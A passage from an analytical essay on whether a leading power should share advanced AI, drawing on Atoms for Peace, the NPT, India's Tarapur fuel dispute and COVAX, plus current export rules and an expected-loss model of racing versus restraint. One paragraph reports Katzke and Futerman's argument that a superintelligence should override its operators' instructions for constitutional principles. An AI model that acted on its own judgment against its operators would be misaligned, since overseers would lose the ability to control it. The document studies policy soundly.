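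- Giving one more country a copy of a finished model costs very little, although running it still takes chips and electricity. A donor with a limited budget has to choose among recipients, and conditions are one way to do so. A coalition that withheld a model from a country would save almost nothing, so it would need some other justification.
- AI can be dangerous in a way that HIV drugs are not. This justifies some safeguards, such as checks that a recipient isn't using a model to design biological weapons, but it doesn't justify asking for diplomatic support.
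- China is not a borrower in a crisis. It has advanced models of its own, so the reward is worth less to it than to a country with none, while giving up the competition would cost it far more than a budget cut.

Defenders of the strategy can reply that AI's benefits may be much larger than those of any past aid. If access to a coalition's AI cured common diseases and doubled a country's growth rate, *R* could be large enough to outweigh large sacrifices and considerable doubt. EU membership worked as an incentive partly because it was so valuable. But that value included treaty rights that older members couldn't easily take away and a vote on the rules, and Amodei's plan offers recipients neither.

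## The record of shared strategic technology

The United States made its Atoms for Peace offer, the precedent behind all three plans from 2024, after it had lost its nuclear monopoly. In *Atoms for Peace*, his speech to the United Nations General Assembly, President Eisenhower (1953) acknowledged that the Soviet Union also had the bomb and that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". America still had many more weapons, but he didn't think this advantage could protect its cities from a surprise attack.

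### Eisenhower's offer

Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give uranium and other nuclear material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and allocate it for medicine, farming and especially electricity in places that lacked it. He hoped the contributions would begin to shrink the world's arsenals. After the failure of the Baruch Plan, he wanted a first step that didn't require worldwide inspection, and he expected early contributions to be small.

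In 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, pointed out to the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that reactors would give more countries the material for bombs. The United States shared nuclear technology anyway, mostly through direct agreements with dozens of countries. It trained foreign scientists, published formerly secret research, and supplied research reactors to countries including Iran, Israel and Pakistan.

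The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957, but it never became the bank Eisenhower had described. The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Few countries asked for any, because they could get fuel directly from the United States. The agency didn't have a working fuel reserve of its own until 2019.

The International Atomic Energy Agency became important for its safeguards. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration against their own measurements, seals and cameras to tell whether any is missing. The agency adopted its first safeguards system only in 1961, after suppliers had already delivered many reactors.

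The American nuclear stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The United States shared civilian nuclear technology generously while building weapons faster than ever, and Aschenbrenner proposes something close to this for superintelligence.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, made the exchange legally binding. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

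They get two promises in return. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

These obligations are very unequal in practice. A country without nuclear weapons must keep its promise from the day it joins, and inspectors check that it does. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament and provides for no inspections or penalties.

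Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty complain that the nuclear powers never kept their commitment under Article VI to pursue disarmament. The world had about 38,000 warheads when the treaty took effect and about 70,000 in 1986. The total has since fallen to about 12,000. American officials can fairly cite this as progress, though the end of the Cold War probably explains more of it than Article VI does. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

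The NPT's members without nuclear weapons have also lost leverage. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so they could have threatened to let it lapse, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. A year later the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that Article VI requires countries to complete disarmament negotiations as well as hold them. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has them has joined it.

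Yet the NPT has lasted, and nuclear weapons have spread far less than people once feared. In 1963 President Kennedy thought that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them today. American promises to defend Germany and Japan were probably part of the reason. Members also benefit from each other's restraint. Argentina, for example, is safer if Brazil has no bomb, whatever the United States does with its own. An AI agreement might similarly survive if the leading country broke its promise, provided the agreement protected the other members from one another. A promise of cheap medicine or economic growth would not give them that reason to stay.

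### India and the fuel for Tarapur

India never signed the NPT, which its officials later called "nuclear apartheid", but it had been one of the main beneficiaries of Atoms for Peace. In 1955 Canada offered it a research reactor as aid, and the next year the United States agreed to supply the reactor's heavy water. India named the reactor CIRUS, for Canada-India Reactor, United States. Both suppliers made India promise to use their contributions only for peaceful purposes, but neither required inspections, and the IAEA didn't yet exist.

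CIRUS started up in 1960. It ran on natural uranium, which India could mine, so the suppliers couldn't stop it by withholding fuel. Like any such reactor, it turned some of that uranium into plutonium. By the mid-1960s India had a plant that extracted the plutonium using a chemical process the Americans had made public.

The United States warned India in 1970 that using the plutonium in any nuclear explosive would break its promise, and the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning in 1971. India didn't accept this interpretation. On 18 May 1974 it set off a device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The term had some basis at the time. The United States had spent years testing nuclear explosions for digging canals and releasing natural gas, and the NPT has an article on sharing their benefits.

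Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The American response was slower, and it affected a different plant.

Tarapur, north of Bombay, was India's first nuclear power station. The American company General Electric built its two reactors, largely with an American government loan, and they began commercial operation in 1969. In a 30-year agreement signed in 1963, the United States agreed to supply all the enriched uranium the station needed, and India agreed to use only American fuel there and to accept inspections. India couldn't enrich uranium itself at the time, so it depended on the United States for the station's fuel.

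In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. After a transition of about two years, the United States could export nuclear fuel to countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India refused. It had accepted inspections at Tarapur, as agreed, but didn't think the United States had any say over its other plants. It also argued that a new American law couldn't cancel an existing agreement. Supporters of the law thought India had little right to complain, because it had used American heavy water to make a bomb.

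For the next four years, nobody in India could be sure that the next shipment would arrive:

- In April 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports, split two to two on a shipment, and President Carter approved it himself.
- In May 1980 the commission unanimously rejected two more shipments. Carter overruled it, partly because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made good relations with India more valuable.
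- In September 1980 the House voted to block the fuel by 298 to 98, but the Senate let it go by 48 to 46. Both chambers had to object, so India would have lost the fuel if two senators had changed sides.
- In 1982 President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed that France would take over as supplier.

France stopped supplying Tarapur when the 1963 agreement ended in 1993, and India later bought fuel from China and Russia. The station kept running, so the cutoff did less damage than India had feared. But India couldn't freely replace its supplier in the worst years, and a small country would have had less bargaining power.

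India made the bomb with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor, which had no inspections, and then nearly lost fuel for the Tarapur power plant, which was inspected. This is fairly good evidence for safeguards, including the ones O'Keefe has in mind for AI. It also shows that a country can keep to the terms and still risk losing its supply, because the supplier can decide that the terms are no longer enough.

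The rules changed again in 2008, when the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters had set up in response to India's nuclear test, to exempt India from its main requirement. India could then buy nuclear fuel and reactors without joining the NPT or opening its military plants to inspection. The United States sought the exemption largely because it wanted a partner against a rising China. Aid donors have likewise adjusted their conditions according to how useful the recipient was to them.

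Scholars disagree about whether India was typical. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Nicholas Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or get nuclear weapons. He suggests that such programmes attract attention and make sanctions more damaging. Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things, and both could be right if research reactors and training are riskier to share than power stations.

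### COVAX

Several governments promised to share COVID-19 vaccines before anyone had developed one. The World Health Organization and two international vaccine bodies, Gavi and CEPI, created COVAX in 2020 as a joint purchasing scheme. Rich and poor countries would buy from a range of possible vaccines and receive doses at the same rate until each had enough for 20% of its people. Donors would pay for 92 poorer countries. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021.

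Many rich countries supported the scheme but made their own deals with manufacturers first. Anthony So and Joshua Woo counted 7.48 billion doses ordered by mid-November 2020. High-income countries, with 14% of the world's people, had reserved 51% of them, more than six times as many per person as everyone else.

Britain began vaccinating on 8 December 2020. The first COVAX shipment for a poorer country reached Ghana eleven weeks later. COVAX relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. India had sent tens of millions of doses abroad by March 2021, when infections surged and its government halted most exports. Supplies to COVAX didn't resume until November.

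By the end of the year COVAX had delivered over 900 million doses, less than half its target. About 9% of Africans were fully vaccinated, compared with around 70% of people in high-income countries. Some donated doses arrived too close to their expiry dates for health services to use.

COVAX delivered nearly two billion doses, two years later than planned, before it closed at the end of 2023. Gavi estimates that it prevented 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries, so the promise to share did a lot of good even though the governments kept it badly. But Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if every country had reached the 20% vaccination target in the first year.

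Governments did not have to be dishonest to delay sharing vaccines. Ministers in London and Delhi answered to voters who wanted vaccines at once, and nothing obliged them to send doses abroad first. They found it easiest to share once their own people had enough, and by then each dose was saving fewer lives.

A defender of leading first can argue that without rich countries' spending, there might have been few vaccines to share. The United States alone spent more than $10 billion on developing and buying vaccines, and early orders from rich countries encouraged companies to build factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. This is a good argument for letting rich countries pay for development, but it doesn't explain why they had to receive so many of the first doses.

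Finished AI models are easy to copy, but sharing them could run into the same difficulty. If a new model could design drugs or defend banks against hackers, and there weren't enough chips to serve everyone, an American president would face the same pressure to put Americans first.

### What countries can get today

Current offers of AI differ in what a country gets, what it must do in return and who can take the benefit away.

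| | What a country gets | In return for | Who can end it | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US diffusion rule** | Permission to buy AI chips, within limits for most countries | Security commitments | The US government | Formally dead since 19 November |
| **American AI Exports Program** | Packages of American chips, models and software to buy | Payment and, in some countries, a US export licence | The US government or the seller | 33 groups of companies ready to sell |
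| **Pax Silica** | Joint projects and some aid | Cooperation on protecting supply chains | Any participant, for its own part | A new declaration and plans for working groups |
| **World AI Cooperation Organisation** | Training, joint research and a seat in the organisation | Signing its agreement | China, for the training it provides | 38 signatories |
| **Open-weight models** | A copy to run and modify | Following the developer's licence | Nobody, once a country has the copy | Possible Chinese limits on foreign downloads |

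The diffusion rule came closest to a general system for sharing, though it shared only the right to buy. When President Biden's officials issued it in January 2025, they described a "trusted technology ecosystem", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule controlled exports of chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

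The Trump administration stopped the rule from taking effect that May but left it in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's later alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the resulting confusion about which parts still applied. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights, and replaced it with a narrower one.

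Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes an exemption for recipients headquartered in the United States, if the exporter reports monthly. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Brazil without a licence, but a Brazilian competitor needs one. The rule may reduce smuggling, but it also steers these countries towards renting computing power from American firms, which makes the countries easier to cut off.

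The rule also covers the remote use of chips, which BIS (2026) explains is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide a company from China or another restricted country with computing power above a threshold equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

For data-centre owners outside the United States, however, the rule resembles the 1978 law. It can apply to chips they already have if they start selling the computing power to different customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, according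 to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS now says an older control always covered some of these arrangements, and that it invites companies that thought otherwise to report themselves. A Malaysian company that bought chips relying on the old guidance can cite only that guidance, which is weaker support than the 30-year agreement India had.

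Within a day of releasing the rule, the Commerce Department announced which groups it had chosen to sell American AI abroad. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that 19 companies will lead the 33 groups, which the department picked after receiving 78 applications. The American AI Exports Program is now officially the American SI Exports Program, because President Trump has ordered the government to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

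Each group offers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications for particular industries, according to ITHome's Chinese news report *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. From 30 November, companies could also apply to form a group around a single foreign deal and supply only the parts the customer needs.

The selected groups get help in finding federal finance and, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, faster decisions on export licences. Foreign governments get a catalogue. The programme aims to get them to choose American AI over Chinese AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme may approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, it adds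 little to what other countries could already buy, and countries too poor to pay gain even less.

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group that Kazakhstan joined in June 2026, offers some direct help. According to IANS's *AI security* (2026), it had 24 members that month, and its projects included $50 million in American aid for an AI logistics system in Panama. On 15 November the United States and nine other participants signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The declaration recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and proposes five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains, security and the use of AI in key industries. None of the five deals with sharing AI revenue or giving members a say over the most advanced models.

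Signing the declaration on AI supply chains didn't guarantee easy access to chips. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates both signed, according to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026). The same day, the US Bureau of Industry and Security released a new rule that requires licences for chips going to either country. The rule exempts shipments to the Emirates that involve only certain approved companies, and shipments to Singapore that involve only American recipients.

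China's World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) gives its members more of a formal role. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reports 38 signatories by November and lists joint research and help with national AI strategies among WAICO's tasks. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the founders.

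The most specific Chinese offer so far is small. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or about 1,000 a year for most of the world's population. At WAICO's first summit, held in Beijing that autumn, an Iranian official called for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. His request suggests that membership did not already provide such access.

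China's larger contribution comes from companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot, which release open-weight models that anyone can download, run and modify. Chatham House cites a count showing that Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded nearly one billion times. Google, Nvidia and other American companies also release open-weight models. Munga distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones such as OLMo, whose developer, the American institute Ai2, also publishes the code and details of the training data. Other researchers can study how OLMo works and even rebuild it, whereas a country that downloads Qwen gets only the finished model and must wait for Alibaba to make the next one.

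Open weights protect users from the kind of cutoff that India faced at Tarapur. If Beijing stopped foreigners from downloading new Chinese models, hospitals and companies could keep using the old ones, though these would gradually fall behind. They would still need chips to run them. Even with each parameter stored in half a byte, Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs the memory of at least 18 H100s.

Downloaded copies of a model create the same danger as CIRUS did, because the developer cannot take them back. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to comply, and nobody can find and inspect every copy. Remote access lets the supplier watch for and stop misuse, but also lets it cut off a hospital for political reasons. It is therefore reasonable to share most models openly and control access to the few that could help someone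 kill large numbers of people.

A country that also needs those few models can limit its dependence by using more than one supplier. A health ministry could run Qwen or Gemma on its own computers for everyday work and rent a more powerful American model for research. If Washington changed its rules, the ministry would lose the research tool but its clinics would stay open. India didn't have that choice at Tarapur, because the 1963 agreement allowed only American fuel.

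## The reply that authoritarian dominance would be worse

Defenders of lead-then-share strategies can accept much of the record of conditional aid and interrupted supplies and still want the United States to lead. They can argue that Western dominance in AI would be less bad than authoritarian dominance. The United States might share late and on its own terms, but the Chinese Communist Party might do far worse with the same power.

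The reply needs four premises:

1. Some state will gain a commanding lead in advanced AI.
2. Without a Western effort to get there first, that state would probably be authoritarian.
3. Authoritarian dominance would be much worse than Western dominance, and perhaps permanent.
4. No third outcome, in which nobody dominates, is attainable.

Leopold Aschenbrenner defends all four in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

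### Who would lead instead

The first premise is easy to accept if it means only that somebody will have the best models, but a slight lead doesn't usually let a state impose its will on others. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, which would make even a short lead decisive. If AI improves more gradually, rivals can keep up and neither side need dominate the other.

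To support the second premise, he argued in 2024 that China could outbuild the United States and steal what it couldn't invent. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the whole United States had. He advised Americans to plan for an all-out Chinese effort.

It is still uncertain whether China is making a bid for AI dominance. The reply also compares a Western race with no Western effort at all, which few critics propose. After a six-month slowdown, the United States would still have most of the world's AI chips and its alliances with the countries that make them. China would be more likely to come first, but not certain to.

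On the fourth premise, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", since each side in a close race would be tempted to cheat. He adds that countries have made poor progress on climate treaties, which he considers a much easier problem. A few lines later he makes a weaker claim, that the odds of a good enough agreement seem slim. Even a small chance of agreement can change the comparison between racing and restraint.

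### Repression with the AI that exists

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both mention China's treatment of the Uyghurs without giving much evidence, but others have documented it in detail. Most outside estimates suggest that from 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang, in north-west China, held a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. China describes the camps as vocational training centres that prevented terrorism.

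Police in Xinjiang used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' visits to people's homes. Human Rights Watch examined the platform's police app in 2019 and found that it treated people as suspicious if they used too much electricity or avoided their neighbours. According to a government bulletin obtained by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps.

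Much of this was ordinary data processing, and it took many people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 security jobs that Xinjiang advertised in the year to July 2017. Officers still had to visit homes, check phones and make arrests. More capable AI might do much of the watching and sorting with far fewer people.

In "AI-tocracy" (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether such technology helps a government stay in control. They matched nearly three million Chinese government contracts with reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest, and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area.

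To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, the economists used the weather, which affects how many people protest but has little to do with local politics. Weather that normally encouraged protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software for both private customers and the police. This counts against the hope that an autocracy will fall behind in AI because it stifles innovation.

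In a second 2023 paper, the same economists found 201 deals in which Chinese companies sold facial recognition abroad, compared with 128 for American companies. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, above all in years of unrest, but showed no such preference for American AI. These countries' institutions also tended to weaken around the time of the purchases. But the imports may not have caused the decline, because a government that is already becoming more repressive will want more surveillance.

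These studies are good evidence that AI helps autocrats control their own populations. They are much weaker evidence about what China would do with power over other countries, since selling cameras to a foreign police force doesn't let Beijing govern that country. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that American technology firms had largely designed and built China's surveillance system.

### Why it might be permanent

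Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. The political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

Soldiers also sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing and went to prison for it, though other commanders obeyed. That October, East German security forces held back from a crowd of about 70,000 in Leipzig, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

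A robotic army could be programmed never to refuse orders. Aschenbrenner imagines one that obeys a single leader, along with lie detectors that can find every disloyal citizen. Amodei adds propaganda from AI companions that get to know people over years and shape their opinions. An autocrat could also consult an AI strategist, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck".

Even if AI did not extend the dictator's life, it might preserve his system after his death. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman described how an institution could use AGI to preserve its goals. Its founders would write down their goals, train AI systems to interpret and enforce them, and store copies of those systems in many places. If one copy changed, the others could restore it.

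The philosopher William MacAskill lists such institutions among the ways people alive today could fix the course of the distant future. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for the Oxford research organisation Forethought, he expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate covers good outcomes as well as bad, so it isn't the probability of permanent tyranny. In a summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he says he isn't very confident that the events he describes will happen.

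In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to MacAskill's earlier work, the economist Robin Hanson argues that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in about a billion years. That would not help the people living under it before then. Hanson also points out that MacAskill wants enough central power to stop change for a while. Such a power might be hard to dismantle afterwards.

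A dictator can make his rule permanent in this way only if his AI reliably obeys him, which requires solving the control problem. Max Tegmark expects that developers won't solve it in time. If he is right, a Chinese victory would not give the Communist Party lasting power. In *The Hopium Wars*, he predicts that racing is more likely to bring an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother than Amodei's "eternal 1991".

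An American lead might prevent Chinese dominance of the world but not permanent repression inside China. Amodei accepts that if several powers had equally strong AI, each could still repress its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He thinks a dominant democratic coalition could limit such abuses. But if the United States promised not to interfere in China's affairs, as Aschenbrenner proposes, a Uyghur in Kashgar might gain very little from an American victory.

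MacAskill separates these dangers more clearly. In *How to make the future better*, he wants to keep democracies from becoming autocratic, make it harder for existing autocracies to entrench themselves with AI, and prevent any autocracy from becoming dominant after AGI. Winning a race would mainly help prevent autocratic dominance abroad, but it could make it harder to keep the winner democratic.

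### Concentration of power inside the winning democracy

Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance, provided the United States remained a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. A superintelligence that could defeat any foreign army could also overpower Congress, the courts and the police. The few people who controlled it, whether in a company, a government project or the security services, would have a much better chance of staging a coup.

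Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as American soldiers can refuse illegal orders. Designing such a system would require political philosophy and legal judgement as well as engineering. A secret, hurried project would leave little time for that work and give the public no say in it.

Power might also concentrate without a coup. MacAskill argues in *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* that human labour would become worthless soon after AGI, which would favour those who could spend the most on running AI. A government that didn't need its citizens as workers or soldiers would have less reason to listen to them. Foreign competition wouldn't necessarily prevent this. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an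 imaginary American company that automates AI research in 2029 and becomes a centre of power even with Chinese rivals close behind.

Aschenbrenner admits that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, but he hopes that Americans will keep to the founders' system of divided power. He says he prefers democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system in which people can experiment and correct their mistakes, not because his values are better than the Chinese Communist Party's. This is a good argument for democracy, but also against giving any government power that nobody could take back.

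Amodei would have democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He wants a complete ban on mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He thinks existing American law might not be enough, because the government could probably record conversations in public places without breaching the Constitution. Sorting through the recordings used to be impractical, but AI could transcribe them all and work out who was loyal. He suggests new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. He also worries about weapons that would need only a handful of people to operate them.

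A dispute with the Defense Department tested two of Amodei's limits a month after he published the essay. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose, though it said it had no plans for either forbidden use. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. A company's terms are a weak safeguard for American democracy if the government can punish the company for insisting on them.

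Several ratings of American democracy have also fallen. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, lowered its score for the United States from 94 out of 100 in its 2010 report to 84 in its 2025 report. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, surveys several hundred colleagues, whose average rating of American democracy fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 55 the following February. In 2026 the V-Dem Institute in Sweden classified the country as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, for the first time in more than fifty years.

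These ratings rely heavily on experts' opinions. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little sign of a worldwide democratic decline in more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, and suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. The United States also remains far freer than China, which scored 9 in Freedom House's 2025 report. But that gap doesn't show how the United States will govern itself decades from now, which anyone who wants to make American leadership permanent has to predict.

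### How people elsewhere compare the two powers

Under Amodei's 2024 plan, the democratic coalition would gain the support of more and more of the world. Surveys from 2025 suggest that this could be difficult. The Pew Research Center found that a median of 35% of people across ten high-income countries had a favourable view of the United States and 32% had a favourable view of China, compared with 51% and 23% a year earlier. In a survey of about 100 countries for the Alliance of Democracies, a Danish foundation, the net rating of the United States (positive views minus negative ones) fell from +22 to −5 in a year, while China's was +14.

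Another survey, by the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, is closer to the choice in the comparative-risk reply. The institute asks South-East Asian officials, academics and businesspeople which power their region should side with if it had to choose. In 2024, 50.5% chose China, but in 2025, 52.3% chose the United States.

None of these polls included a question about superintelligence, and people who dislike an American president may still prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance. A popular power could also treat other countries badly once it no longer needed their approval. The polls are therefore weak evidence about which outcome would be worse, but they are a reason not to assume that the rest of the world already agrees with the reply.

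### An expected-loss comparison

Suppose losing control of AI is a total loss of 1, and Western dominance is a loss of 0.1. Let *A* be the loss from authoritarian dominance. If the West races, there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI. If they keep control, there is a 20% chance of authoritarian dominance. If the West holds back, these chances are 10% and 40%. In every other case, the West dominates.

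| | Control lost | Authoritarian dominance | Western dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 20% | 16% | 64% |
| **Restraint** | 10% | 36% | 54% |

The expected loss from racing is 0.2 + 0.16*A* + 0.064, or 0.264 + 0.16*A*. The expected loss from restraint is 0.1 + 0.36*A* + 0.054, or 0.154 + 0.36*A*. Racing is therefore better only if *A* is above 0.55, that is, if authoritarian dominance would be more than 55% as bad as losing control altogether.

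The figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the answer depends on each.

| Change to the example | Racing is better only if *A* is above |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0.55 |
| **Racing brings a 15% chance of lost control** | 0.34 |
| **Racing brings a 30% chance of lost control** | 0.92 |
| **If control is kept, restraint brings a 60% chance of authoritarian dominance** | 0.34 |
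| **If control is kept, restraint brings a 30% chance of authoritarian dominance** | 0.92 |
| **A dominant Western power has an even chance of becoming just as bad as an authoritarian one** | 0.70 |
| **If control is kept, restraint brings a 20% chance that nobody dominates, at no loss** | 0.94 |

The last row shows why the fourth premise is so important. A one-in-five chance of a workable treaty would nearly remove the case for racing in this example, even if Aschenbrenner is right that such a treaty is unlikely. However, the example leaves out the drawbacks of a settlement in which nobody dominates.

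The two sides disagree most about how much racing adds to the risk of losing control. Aschenbrenner thinks a healthy lead would give the United States time for safety work. If that work kept the risk from racing at 10%, the same as under restraint, racing would be the better choice as long as authoritarian dominance was worse than Western dominance. Tegmark thinks hurrying to AGI will almost certainly end in a loss of control. At an 80% risk, racing would be the worse choice even if authoritarian dominance counted as a total loss.

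A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought Amodei and Tegmark disagreed about how to weigh the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of lasting authoritarian rule. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and guessed that he saw a 50 to 75% chance of permanent authoritarianism if nobody acted to prevent it. If the guess is right, he and Tegmark could agree that racing is dangerous and still reach opposite conclusions.

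People also disagree about *A* itself. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb when some scientists feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. Cold Warriors who thought it better to be dead than Red disagreed.

Much of this depends on whether an authoritarian power's rule would last. Suppose permanent tyranny counts as a loss of 0.9 and temporary tyranny as 0.3. If the two are equally likely, *A* is 0.6, and racing is slightly better in the original example. If the chance of permanence is only 40%, *A* falls to 0.54, and restraint is slightly better. MacAskill's doubts about permanence would be enough to change the answer.

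### Do critics treat the two sides as equivalent?

Defenders of an American lead sometimes accuse its critics of treating the United States and China as moral equals. Some critics go further, such as Current Affairs, which calls China more rational and trustworthy abroad than the United States. It cites the Vietnam War, the wars that followed the September 11 attacks, the capture of Venezuela's president and Trump's threats to take Greenland, and says China has done nothing comparable.

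China has fought fewer wars than the United States in recent decades, but it also had far less power to fight far from home. It invaded Vietnam in 1979, uses its coastguard against Philippine ships in disputed waters, and has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force. It is therefore uncertain how China would behave with a decisive advantage. The same is true of the United States, although its longer record as the strongest power gives us more to judge it by.

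Most of the arguments against racing don't depend on whether authoritarian dominance would be worse than American dominance. Katzke and Futerman say they would prefer American dominance if the United States remained liberal. Rendall and colleagues call Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, but add that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. Tegmark says his argument holds regardless of the reader's political preferences.

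The expected-loss example doesn't assume that authoritarian and Western dominance are equally bad either. If authoritarian dominance counts as a loss of 0.5, it is five times as bad as Western dominance, and restraint is still the better choice. If the two were equally bad, racing would be pointless unless domination by anyone was worse than losing control of AI.

### Has "less bad" excused too much?

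During the Cold War, American officials often defended their allies by comparing them with communists. In her 1979 essay "Dictatorships and Double Standards", Jeane Kirkpatrick, later Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, argued that friendly autocrats were usually less repressive than revolutionary ones and more likely to make way for democracy. She saw no historical grounds for expecting radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves.

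Such comparisons helped excuse abuses. In December 1982 Reagan said that Guatemala's military ruler, Efraín Ríos Montt, was getting "a bum rap" over human rights. A UN-backed commission later found that the Guatemalan army had committed genocide against Maya communities between 1981 and 1983. Kirkpatrick's prediction was also wrong. By 1990 Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had replaced communist rule with elected governments, with hardly any violence.

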